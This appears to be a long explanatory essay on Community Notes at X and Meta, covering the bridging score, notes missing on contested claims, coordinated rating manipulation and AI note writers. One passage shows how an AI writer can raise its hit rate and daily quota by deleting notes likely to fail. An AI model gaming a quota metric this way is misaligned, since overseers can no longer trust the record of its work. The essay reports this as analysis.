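Professional fact-checkers sign their work, and many receive abuse for it. Signing lets readers check a journalist's expertise and hold the organisation responsible for mistakes. Professionals also work on assigned subjects, whereas volunteers choose what interests them.

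Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0 per cent of those on Meta's Instagram carried a community note, compared with 20.5 per cent of those on X. Some of the Instagram posts without a note misled people about childhood vaccines, promoted nicotine pouches as good for health, or alleged that New York's mayoral election was fraudulent.

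Meta replied that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the professional programme, and that its notes are newer than X's. Both sets of figures can be right, because volunteers may write many notes about other things. The 3 per cent figure shows that Meta's volunteers have not taken over the professionals' work. It covers only what one organisation chose to check, so it doesn't show what share of all false posts on Instagram go uncorrected.

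For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026), Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. He used an AI model to pick out those about American politics, checked 5 per cent of its decisions by hand, and agreed with nine in ten of those. About a quarter of the notes were political, and many of these offered unnecessary context or opinions rather than fact-checks.

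Some of the volunteers' unsigned notes debunked claims by politicians. Meta used to forbid its professional partners from flagging such claims, so it was this rule, not fear, that stopped journalists who signed their work from doing the same.

Outsiders can't calculate how many notes fail on Meta's platforms because Meta publishes only a selection of recent successful ones. Its Oversight Board said in March 2026 that the company had promised to release data comparable to X's. Until it does, Meta's contributors leave a smaller public trail than X's, but researchers have less data for checking the contributors' work.

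### The signed work underneath

Contributors usually look for a source to link to, often a professional one, rather than investigate a claim from scratch. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* describes notes as often relying on professional fact-checkers, Wikipedia and news media. Miller and colleagues cite research by Borenstein and colleagues, who found that notes on misleading claims that had already been documented were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. They also cite Zhao and Naaman, who found that the crowd is faster than professionals but tends to build on their work when a claim is common.

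For these claims, a note hides its writer's name but links to an article that may name the journalist who reported it. An angry reader who follows the link may then direct some of their anger at the journalist, who did not write the note and may not know it exists.

If professional fact-checkers publish less because of abuse or lack of money, volunteers will have fewer articles to cite. They could go directly to official statistics or original documents, as many notes probably do already. That would take more time, and most of them would still not see their notes appear under the post.

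## Ranking notes by agreement between opposing raters

Bridging, which rewards agreement between opposing raters, makes it hard for one side's volunteers to get a note displayed with only their own votes. Contrary to another claim in Premise 3, readers may still see notes as partisan, because they cannot see who approved a note, more of the notes are attached to one party's posts, and X often shows no note when the parties disagree most about a claim.

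### How X scores a note

In the Birdwatch pilot, a note needed 84 per cent approval, which raters from one side could supply on their own. If eighteen of a note's twenty raters leaned the same way and all liked it, the note had at least 90 per cent approval whatever the other two thought. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) sets out a replacement that credits a note only for approval that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. *Bridging Systems* (Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, 2023) describes the wider family of such methods as systems that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides. A ranking can do this well without being a good guide to which claims are true.

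The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings contributors have given, using this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

Li and colleagues explain the terms roughly as follows:

- The overall mean is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
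- The rater intercept is how much more or less generous one rater is than the rest.
- The rater factor is the rater's position on the main line that divides raters. Its sign gives the side, and its size gives the distance from the middle.
- The note factor is how much more the note appeals to one side than to the other.
- The note intercept is the approval that remains after the other terms have explained what they can. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

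The algorithm has no data on how people vote. It gives similar factors to people who tend to like and dislike the same notes, so Pratt's supporters and opponents would get factors with opposite signs if they regularly rated notes in opposite ways.

In a simplified example with invented ratings, twenty people rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.2 and every rater intercept is 0. Sixteen raters have a factor of +1 and four have a factor of −1.

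All sixteen rate Note A helpful and all four rate it not helpful, so its average rating is 0.8. To reproduce these ratings, the note's intercept and factor must satisfy two equations:

0.2 + intercept + factor = 1 (the sixteen)

0.2 + intercept − factor = 0 (the four)

Adding the equations gives 0.4 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.3 and the factor is 0.5. Twelve of the sixteen raters on one side and three of the four on the other rate Note B "helpful", an average of 0.75 on each side. Since the sides agree, its factor is 0, and its intercept is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55.

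| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the sixteen | 16 | 12 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the four | 0 | 3 |
| Average rating | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Reaches the threshold of 0.40 | No | Yes |

Note A is more popular, but only Note B passes. In this simple version, the score is the average of the two sides' averages, minus the overall mean, so the four raters on one side together count as much as the sixteen on the other. Another hundred favorable ratings from the larger side would not help Note A.

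### Why a good note may still wait

X's actual system is more cautious. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes how it pulls every estimate towards zero, and pulls intercepts five times as hard as factors. When approval could reflect either a note's quality or its raters' viewpoint, the algorithm therefore tends to credit viewpoint. For the note intercept, the pull works like adding about nine ratings that earn the note nothing:

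score = average unexplained approval × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9).

With its twenty ratings, Note B would score 0.55 × 20 ÷ 29, or about 0.38, just below the threshold. It would need four more equally good ratings to pass. Its real score would be lower, because the algorithm would attribute some of the approval from the larger side to viewpoint. Note A could never pass if people kept rating it in the same way, because its score would only approach 0.30. X would still give both notes the status Needs More Ratings.

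The formula can also lower a note's score after a favourable rating, as Laprevotte points out. Suppose Note B has twenty-four ratings and scores exactly 0.40. If someone who rates almost every note helpful then rates this one helpful, the rating is only 0.3 above the algorithm's prediction for that person. That is less than the 0.40 the note needs on average, so its score falls to 0.397.

A note that passes 0.40 still needs a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, a limit that Note A would also fail, and a minimum balance of helpful to unhelpful ratings. X then waits briefly before displaying the note. Every hour it recalculates the scores for about three million notes and 1.5 million raters, and it locks each note's status two weeks after the note was written. Since late 2025 X has also run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has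 first evaluated them.

### What the score measures

The score measures agreement across the main line of division among raters. In the United States, where X developed and tested the system, that line roughly follows the left-right divide. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (2025) notes that researchers have hardly examined how well one line represents politics in other settings. In a country with several parties, or one divided mainly by region or religion, raters at both ends of the line could approve a note that offends a group the line does not capture.

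Accuracy affects the score only through the raters, who may or may not check the link, because nothing in the formula refers to the claim or the source. The raters seem to do reasonably well. Doctors found nearly all of a sample of COVID-19 notes accurate, and Laprevotte cites research in which Birdwatch notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. But a high score is better evidence that a note is right than a low score is that a note is wrong, so Note A may still be accurate.

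The score also does not measure how neutral a note looks to the public. Raters are volunteers, who may not judge notes as the public would. Approval from both sides can reassure readers only if they know about it, and a displayed note does not mention it. X could test how much readers care by telling some of them, under the note, that raters who usually disagree found it helpful.

The limited evidence on readers' reactions is mildly encouraging. Before launch, X's designers tested mock-ups of notes on posts about Covid, Nancy Pelosi and Trump. Baxter and colleagues recall people across the political spectrum saying that they generally liked the person who had posted but appreciated the note. The ranking had not selected these notes, so participants were reacting to the wording and to the idea that the notes came from the community. In an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues, Trump supporters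 still trusted real notes that had passed the ranking less than Biden supporters did, so bridging evidently does not remove the partisan difference in trust.

### Silence where the sides disagree most

The false claim about the Los Angeles count should have been easy to correct. On the night of 3 June 2026, the Associated Press's automated feed added one batch of votes in two steps, sixty seconds apart. The first step covered a group of candidates that included Karen Bass, the incumbent, and Nithya Raman, and the second covered a group that included Spencer Pratt. Pratt gained 21,870 votes in total, more than Bass (12,850) or Raman (9,521), but people cited a screenshot from the minute in between as proof that he had received none of 24,000 new votes.

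DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on this claim in X's public data, under 29 posts that people had viewed about 25 million times. Fifty-one debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results page. None of the 60 appeared. The Toronto dashboard NoteTracker, which separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classed nearly all of them as having no consensus, so a shortage of ratings was not the cause. They were probably like Note A rather than Note B.

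Corrections from the claimants' own side did not break the deadlock either. Bill Essayli, the Trump administration's top prosecutor in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and said, "Each candidate received votes in every update." In principle, a source like Essayli should persuade Pratt's supporters, because he had no obvious motive to help the other side. DiResta concludes that partisan disagreement can block a basic fact-check.

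DiResta's other case is a false rumour that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, had been in a mental hospital. *Talarico's Campaign-Trail Absence Sparks False Rumor* (Gore, 2026) reports that he had missed several days of campaigning in early October with flu, and that an Ohio mental health centre denied he had been a patient there. DiResta's AI note writer submitted a note on the rumour, and DiResta uses the story to illustrate how hard it is to get raters to agree on facts. The evidence was weaker than in the Los Angeles case, where anyone could look up the votes. Raters had to take the word of Talarico and a clinic, and those who already distrusted him could reasonably doubt the note.

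The problem goes beyond these two cases. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found notes on only 13 of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the midterms. X had left 93.1 per cent of the claims unflagged. Indicator's *Faked Up 26* describes a sample from Election Day 2024 in which 29 per cent of the fact-checkable posts carried a displayed note. A third of the displayed notes were on posts that made no checkable claim.

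Bridging doesn't explain all of these failures, because posts also go without a visible note when nobody writes one or too few people rate it. The problem also extends beyond elections. *The trust consensus paradox*, by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found visible notes on only 10 per cent of sampled high-engagement falsehoods about hurricanes Helene and Milton, and these notes took 46 hours on average to appear. Millions of people had seen the posts that the Pratt notes addressed, and many had argued against the claim in public. This makes it less likely that the notes' raters were too alike, a possibility DiResta considers because people mostly rate notes on posts they happen to see.

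ISD suggests that showing notes more often on controversial posts might reduce confidence in the whole programme, so withholding them may be necessary for people to trust the notes that do appear. The Los Angeles data lend this some support. Eight of the sixty notes argued that the false claim was true, and the ranking kept those off the posts as well. One of them put the odds against an innocent explanation at trillions to one. A system that used a simple majority vote could have displayed some of these notes if enough people who believed the claim had voted. DiResta still supports the programme as a complement to professional fact-checking, and says it works very well on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images, which no party has a reason to defend.

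The defence may be right about trust, though ISD describes a possible decline that nobody has measured. Even so, it does not justify premise 3. The ranking stops people from seeing these corrections as partisan by not showing them the corrections. People who see a viral falsehood without a note may assume that the claim was checked and held up. Those who know it is false may suspect X of protecting one side, particularly when X's owner has been spreading it.

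### Whose posts get the notes

Even if every displayed note is fair, the notes taken together may look partisan. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied English-language notes that described posts from January 2023 to June 2024 as misleading, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. They found 2.3 times as many flagged posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025), so the number of Republican users alone doesn't explain the gap.

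The three researchers conclude that Republicans share more misinformation and that rater bias cannot explain the difference. In a statement from Wolfson College, Oxford, Mosleh argued that the result undercuts the reason Musk and Zuckerberg gave for dropping fact-checkers, which was that fact-checkers are biased against Republicans. Volunteers had produced a similar imbalance under a rule that requires agreement across viewpoints.

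The ranking applies only to notes that someone has written, however, so it cannot correct a bias in which posts volunteers choose to check. Suppose each party's supporters publish 1,000 misleading posts. Volunteers write notes on 400 of one party's posts and 200 of the other's, and half of the notes in each group are approved. X then displays 200 notes on one side and 100 on the other, although both sides published the same number of misleading posts and the ranking applied the same standard to every note.

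Contributors choose in a partisan way, as Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found in the Birdwatch pilot. Twitter's team knew about this problem, since Wojcik and colleagues cite the paper and thank Rand as a member of their advisory board.

Partisan motives may do less harm in this system than in an ordinary argument. Someone eager to embarrass the other party has a reason to search its posts carefully, and the note then has to satisfy people who would rather it were wrong. The two sides' biases roughly cancel out if both search equally hard, but not if one side has more writers or more energetic ones. The 2.3 figure is therefore good evidence that misleading posts by Republicans were more common, because raters on the right had to accept many of the notes, but it is weaker evidence of how much more common they were.

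Observers can still read the result as partisan. *Social media savvy Democrats request Community Notes on Twitter twice as often*, a commentator's blog post on Science 2.0, takes the same study to show that Democrats mobilise to demand notes, and says Republicans are merely "caught twice as often". The study counted notes, not requests for them, but the commentator's suspicion is the same as in the invented example, and it is not foolish. People who blame both parties for misinformation might well rate a lopsided set of notes lower, as they did lopsided news sources in Shin's experiments. The programme, rather than an individual contributor, then looks partisan, and that can weaken every note it displays.

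### Gaming the ranking

Organised groups can also exploit the agreement rule by withholding agreement. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 general election to remove notes from posts by the Conservative Party, its candidates and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They wrote notes saying that no note was needed, sometimes in identical words, and rated 97 per cent of the corrective notes on those posts as unhelpful. The operation covered 84 posts, and notes on them lost their helpful status more often than usual. Indicator could not establish who ran it, and found that some of the accounts' objections were correct.

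The scoring formula helps explain how five accounts could matter. With twenty-four ratings, Note B scores 0.40. If a rater whom the algorithm classifies as neutral then marks it not helpful, its score drops to about 0.38, and it needs four more ratings as good as its earlier ones to recover. Five such raters would leave it needing twenty more, which many notes never get.

Because the algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, someone can seem neutral by rating ordinary notes fairly for months, then lie about the few that matter. Alexander Stewart of Indiana University told Indicator that X's algorithm is "bad at inferring people's bias". He and his colleagues found in simulations that 5 to 20 per cent of raters could hide chosen notes. Accounts can also fake agreement between the parties to get a note published, according to research that Laprevotte cites.

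Hiding a note is much easier than getting one published. In Laprevotte's tests of the present system, a single established account suppressed 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together got only 4.0 per cent of their targets published. A manipulated programme will therefore more often fail to show a note than present one party's propaganda as the verdict of readers. This is an advantage for premise 3, but it does not help the people whom a hidden note would have warned. Steve Nowottny, editor of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called notes "a fragile safeguard at best".

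Both sides make accusations. Days before the 2024 American election, The Federalist's *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024) alleged that Kamala Harris's campaign used a Discord server to direct volunteers to manipulate X, including its notes. The Federalist is a conservative outlet with an interest in the charge, and its report needs more corroboration than Indicator's, which analysed what the accounts did. But a reader who believes either report has reason to blame the other side when a note is missing. The Tow Center documented more open campaigns against notes on Telegram, which probably taught many subscribers to see ratings as something to organise.

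Researchers have proposed defences such as filtering out unreliable raters and estimating how good each rater's judgement is. X has tightened its rating thresholds, which makes it harder to promote a bad note but also delays good ones.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's own proposal, from November 2026, is meant to publish more notes without lowering the standard. It starts with notes that, like Note B, were well received on both sides but had too few ratings. Among 529,847 notes that had the status Needs More Ratings and met all of the core model's other conditions, about a third were popular enough to pass if further ratings matched the ones they had. But 69 per cent of those at least 180 days old received no more ratings from established raters after the first three days.

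The proposed rule compares a new note with notes that X has already published. It uses eight measures, four for each side of the main division: the weight of the ratings in favour, the weight of those against, the number of ratings, and the number from people far from the middle. One note beats another if it does at least as well on all eight. X would publish a note if

- it beats at least five notes that X published in the past;
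- no note that X rated not helpful beats it;
- its total support is worth about eight typical ratings;
- it would still meet these conditions after one more strongly negative rating from either side.

The rule treats X's earlier decisions as precedents, even across subjects. A note about vaccines may qualify because X once published a note about football that had weaker support. An extra favourable rating can never count against a note, as it can under the current score.

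Laprevotte took the precedents from notes written before 10 November 2025 and tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between then and the end of August 2026. X had published 91,670 of these. The new rule would have published 105,019, including 69,074 of X's. Used alongside X's existing system, it would have added 35,945 notes, an increase of 39 per cent. X eventually rated only 31 of these not helpful. Where both systems published a note, the rule usually published it first, by a median of 0.9 hours.

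Laprevotte judged the extra notes by ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, who are less likely than others to have come to a note because they cared about the post. Of their ratings, 85.8 per cent were favourable for the extra notes, compared with 86.5 per cent for notes that only X published and 92.0 per cent for notes that both systems published. Lowering X's threshold produced worse notes than the rule did, although a loosened version of the newer Gaussian scorer did slightly better than the rule.

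The test has limits because Laprevotte replayed old ratings, and displaying a note changes who rates it afterwards. About a third of the notes that the rule admitted early would have failed it by the time X locked their status, so X would have to keep checking them. The rule also makes it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier for them to get notes published. One account could suppress 5.6 per cent of its targets instead of 24.4 per cent, but five accounts could get 17.7 per cent of theirs published instead of 4.0 per cent. This trade-off is awkward for a programme that depends on not looking partisan, since a planted note discredits it more than a missing one.

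The rule would probably have done little for the Los Angeles notes. To beat a precedent, a note needs at least as much support on each side and no more opposition, so a note that Pratt's supporters overwhelmingly reject would beat few precedents. The rule could bring notes that both sides already like to more people sooner, but a correction that one party has decided to resist would still not appear.

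## AI that drafts notes for people to rate

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight automated accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the notes that X displayed, according to Indicator. For Premise 4 to hold, such writers must produce corrections that raters from both sides accept, without exposing any person as the author. They mostly do both. Raters judge AI notes about as helpful as human notes on the same posts, or slightly more so, and readers see no author's name. But AI writers have not ended the deadlock over claims like the one about the Los Angeles count, and X's rules give their operators a reason to avoid such claims.

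### Feeds, the entry test and quotas

Volunteers may write a note on any post, but an AI note writer has to choose from feeds, which are X's lists of posts that users have questioned. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, describe four feeds, which they measured in June 2026.

| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts a day | Median age of a post | Share covered of posts where a volunteer's note succeeded |
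|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, with the strongest demand | 428 | 10 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign, such as a user asking Grok if the post is true | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73.4% |

Posts usually enter the XXL feed first and move into the smaller ones as more people ask about them. A larger share of the posts in the smaller feeds therefore deserve a note, but those posts are older. More than a quarter of the posts that got a successful note from a volunteer never reached even the XXL feed, so no AI writer could have written about them.

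A new AI writer must first submit practice notes, and X automatically checks the latest 50:

- At least 95 per cent must have links that open.
- A classifier must find at least 98 per cent free of harassment and abuse.
- ClaimOpinion, a model that X trained on contributors' past ratings, scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without giving an opinion. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of helpful notes, and no more than 30 per cent may score below the weakest twentieth.

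This is a low bar. A writer could pass with 15 notes that beat the weakest fifth, 20 that fall a little short, and 15 that are worse than almost anything X has displayed. The test doesn't check whether a note is true, which X leaves to the raters. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Thirteen never submitted 50 notes, 15 passed but never published anything, and 32 went on to write notes for people to rate.

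After that, X limits how many notes a writer may submit each day. The limit depends on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) ÷ all counted notes.

The counted notes include those that remain undecided. X works out the rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the better figure. The 14-day figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that a writer does not suffer for choosing a post few people saw. Here are three invented records of 100 counted notes each:

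| Helpful | Not helpful | Undecided or deleted | Hit rate | Notes allowed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 82 | 10% | 50 |
| 14 | 0 | 86 | 14% | 170 |
| 24 | 4 | 72 | 20% | 500 |

Doubling the hit rate from 10 to 20 per cent multiplies the limit by ten. The writer in the middle row is the same as in the top row, but deleted its four worst notes before raters could reject them. Deleted notes still count in the total but are not subtracted from the helpful ones, so the limit more than triples.

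Volunteers would do badly under these rules. Among their notes with enough ratings to count, 10.4 per cent are rated helpful and 9.0 per cent not helpful, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4 per cent. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day and would be limited to the Small feed. The Large and XL feeds require a hit rate of at least 5 per cent, and the XXL feed also requires 100 more helpful notes than not helpful ones in the past 90 days.

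### How the Community Writer works

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, uses the same public interface as AI writers built by outsiders and has the same limits. Its code is public, so how it works is unusually well documented.

The Community Writer first chooses posts using a model that estimates each post's chance of getting a helpful note, based on its text, its likes and reposts, and the author's history of receiving notes. It skips this step for the Small feed, where demand is strongest, but drops five in six posts from the XXL feed.

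Two language models then research each remaining post on the web and on X. One is Grok 4.20, which works from detailed instructions. The other is a version of Grok that X trained further on notes that contributors had found helpful. Each model either declines to write a note or produces up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best.

Next, three automated checks are meant to filter out drafts that would fail. The first predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. The second compares it with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, to avoid repeating a mistake. The third examines screenshots of the post and the sources. If a draft says a video is old, for example, the linked page has to show the same video.

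After submitting a note, the Community Writer may try an improved version one hour and three hours later, if the original has not yet succeeded and the new text differs enough. It also checks the note's ratings every minute. Once three have arrived, a statistical model estimates whether the note will fail, based partly on how left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters have voted. If failure looks likely, the Community Writer deletes the note so that volunteers stop spending time on it.

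In June 2026 the XXL feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer flagged 116,649 of them as worth researching, drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on 8,981. Of the posts with submitted notes, 946 got a helpful note. Most of the posts it left alone presumably needed no note.

Miller and colleagues found that the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all the notes proposed that month and 52 per cent of those that succeeded, while its notes received only 22 per cent of the ratings. Of those ratings, 29 per cent went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17 per cent for the best human writers. Early deletion accounts for part of this efficiency, because a note deleted after four ratings collects no more. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60 per cent of the time.

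### Do AI notes do better than human ones?

Published comparisons of AI and human notes appear to contradict one another. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. X displayed a larger share of the human notes. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes tighter regulation of platforms, found that X displayed a larger share of the AI notes when it analysed all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to late March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI writers. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, also found AI notes ahead in the following months.

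| | Notes compared | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | Notes on posts that their AI writer had chosen | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | All notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes since Collaborative Notes began | 14.1% | 9.0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from which posts the volunteers wrote notes on. Their success rate in Li and Bakker's data is twice their rate in R Street's, although the periods overlap. Across X, volunteers write about many posts that hardly anyone sees, and in nearly a fifth of their notes they argue that the post is not misleading, which the interface does not let AI writers do. Volunteers do much better on posts that other users have already asked about. Much of the AI advantage that R Street found therefore probably comes from a better choice of posts rather than better notes.

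Li and Bakker's AI writer fell behind because its notes often came later. At the time, AI writers could write a note on a post only after enough people had flagged it. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI note. A typical human note got 51 ratings and a typical AI note got 22, and X's formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. They first recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. AI notes then scored slightly higher, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes. Few notes of either kind had enough of these ratings to pass the threshold, and the difference in how many passed could easily be due to chance. Li and Bakker also compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other. X displayed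 nearly the same share of each, 21.6 per cent of the AI notes and 22.8 per cent of the human ones.

When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were identical 71 per cent of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8 per cent of cases and the human note in 13.2 per cent. AI notes had a clearer advantage in avoiding rejection, with raters judging 1.1 per cent of them not helpful, compared with 4.1 per cent of human notes.

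Since then X has opened feeds that let AI writers start much earlier, and the Community Writer is now often first. Miller and colleagues report that the combined number of human and AI notes reaching helpful status each day rose by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, 42 per cent of the posts with a helpful note had no human note, helpful or not, while 30 per cent had no AI note. Some of those AI notes may have replaced notes that volunteers would otherwise have written, but because the total grew, AI has probably added many corrections that X would not have displayed without it.

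### Which raters like AI notes

For premise 4, it matters who approves of AI notes as well as how many do. Li and Bakker sorted raters by their rater factors, X's estimates of their viewpoints. They then averaged each note's share of "helpful" ratings:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

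All three groups preferred AI notes, but right-leaning raters did so by only about half as much as the others. These averages don't allow for the fact that some people rate more generously than others and some notes are easier to like. Li and Bakker therefore fitted a statistical model to all 108,169 ratings, scoring them from 0 to 1 as X does. In that model, the extra credit an AI note gets from a rater with factor f is

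AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × f − 0.190 × f².

For a neutral rater (f = 0), the advantage is 0.104, or about a tenth of the scale. It is 0.100 for a left-leaning rater with f = −0.5 but only 0.013 for a right-leaning rater with f = +0.5, and it disappears at about +0.55. Further to the right, the model predicts that people will rate human notes higher. A curve of this kind is least reliable at its ends, but a simpler version that puts raters into three groups gives a similar result, with an advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

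This helps explain why better ratings did not get more AI notes displayed. Under bridging, higher ratings from the left and the centre do little to get a note displayed unless the right also rates it more highly. Across the full sample, AI notes scored 0.25 on average and human notes 0.24.

Right-leaning raters may be less favorable to the AI notes because of the sources they cite. The AI notes cited Reuters about five times as often as the human notes did, and Snopes more than five times as often, while volunteers were far more likely to link to posts on X. Li and Bakker had instructed their AI writer to look for sources across the political spectrum, but conservatives may still see Reuters as a source from the other political side.

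Raters can also say what they disliked about a note, and their answers are the most direct evidence of whether they see AI notes as partisan. On posts with both kinds of note, raters who found fault called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4 per cent of the time and human notes 22.3 per cent of the time. They were also less likely to say that AI notes contained opinion or speculation. R Street found a larger difference among ratings of "not helpful", 21.2 per cent for AI notes against 33.3 per cent for human ones. The raters knew which notes came from AI because the rating form labels them. However, they were volunteers, and the wider public may react differently.

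### Notes that people and AI write together

AI can also help after people have written notes. Supernotes, a method De and other researchers developed in 2025, merges the notes proposed on a post into a single note with wider appeal, and uses a model of past ratings to predict how helpful raters will find it. Laprevotte explains that the researchers did this because X never shows any note on 91 per cent of the posts that have at least one proposed. If several failed notes each contain something useful, a merged note might succeed.

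The researchers tested Supernotes on recruited participants outside X. Li and Bakker point out that participants in such tests may respond partly to what they think the researchers want. The tests also don't reproduce the timing and limited attention that determine whether a real note gets enough ratings.

Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors help revise, test AI drafting on the platform itself. The system replaces a version much more readily if raters have rejected it than if they have found it helpful.

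De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May 2026, which covered 10,600 posts. They used a language model to sort contributors' suggestions into seven kinds, after checking that its labels mostly matched those of two human readers. About 40 per cent of suggestions challenged a claim, 21 per cent argued about whether the post needed a note, and 16 per cent asked for more context. Another 4.8 per cent objected to AI writing notes.

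The AI took up 37.7 per cent of criticisms of its sources and 31.3 per cent of suggestions about wording, but only 4 per cent of objections to AI and 1.2 per cent of moral or personal judgements. A reply to a draft about the Los Angeles count that linked to the county's results page would have had a fair chance of changing the draft, while a reply calling Pratt's supporters fools would have had almost none. This filtering keeps out some of the material that would make a note look partisan, but it could also keep out a legitimate complaint that a note was unfair.

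Revision improved the notes. Among the 285 revisions that De and colleagues could analyse, those that acted on a challenge to a claim raised the note's score by about 0.085 more than those that did not, a useful gain when the threshold is 0.40. Gains were smaller after suggestions from people at the political extremes.

Yet only 1.8 per cent of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status. The rate is low partly because X treats each revision as a new note, so one post can account for several failures. But if the figure covers every version, about 345 notes succeeded, enough for at most 3 per cent of the posts. The larger problem is a shortage of raters. The typical Collaborative Note got ratings from five people across all its versions, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human notes. Only 41 per cent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, so each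 revision has to win approval almost from scratch. The people who rated Collaborative Notes were also mostly experienced raters, and they were more politically divided than the raters of other notes.

Of the posts with these notes, 76.5 per cent had no other note. De and colleagues see this as a sign that Collaborative Notes extend the programme's coverage. But few people may have seen or cared about these posts, which would explain both the lack of other notes and the shortage of raters.

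### What AI notes get wrong

In October 2025 an AI note writer with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note on an MSNBC video of a large crowd at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. The note said the video was from 2017, but it was new. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that the note never won approval, so only contributors should have seen it, but screenshots of it spread and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the screenshots, which has since disappeared. Zesty Walnut Grackle later acknowledged the mistake.

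The raters had done their job, but the note still did harm because a screenshot of a draft looks much like a verdict from the community. The account published 1,143 notes between the start of September and the middle of November, more than any other contributor (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). The Community Writer's screenshot check looks for this kind of error, but other operators don't have to use one.

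CJR found stranger errors in other notes. One said that an incident in September 2025 had taken place after Donald Trump's presidency ended, and another called him a private citizen. Raters rejected both. Language models learn from text that stops at some date, and the AI writers seem not to have checked what had happened since. Quality also varied widely between writers. In R Street's data, seven AI writers with more than 2,000 notes each had success rates above 86 per cent among notes that reached a verdict, while two small ones had rates of 32 and 46 per cent.

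More often, an AI note is accurate but unnecessary. R Street gives the example of a note that correctly identified a meme character's origin under a post that was only making a joke. Half of all "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the note was not needed, compared with 42 per cent for human notes, and Li and Bakker found the same weakness. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes the first AI writer to get a note displayed. R Street reports that the writer's first version produced too many poor notes until Young gave it a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. People whose jokes are corrected may well conclude, with some reason, that the corrector doesn't understand humour.

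In Li and Bakker's study, raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect about as often when AI wrote it (24.0 per cent) as when a human did (22.6 per cent). These are only raters' impressions, and none of these evaluations had experts check whether the AI notes were true, as doctors once did for volunteers' notes on COVID-19. Raters might also miss errors more easily in polished notes with plenty of links, a danger that Li and colleagues foresaw.

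### Who is exposed

An AI writer's operator faces even less exposure than a volunteer with an alias. X can trace the operator's account, but raters see only a bird name and a label, and readers see neither. CJR notes that X doesn't know how outside developers build their writers. When the No Kings note was wrong, MSNBC journalists faced the public accusations. Hiding the author protects the person responsible for a note even when the note is wrong.

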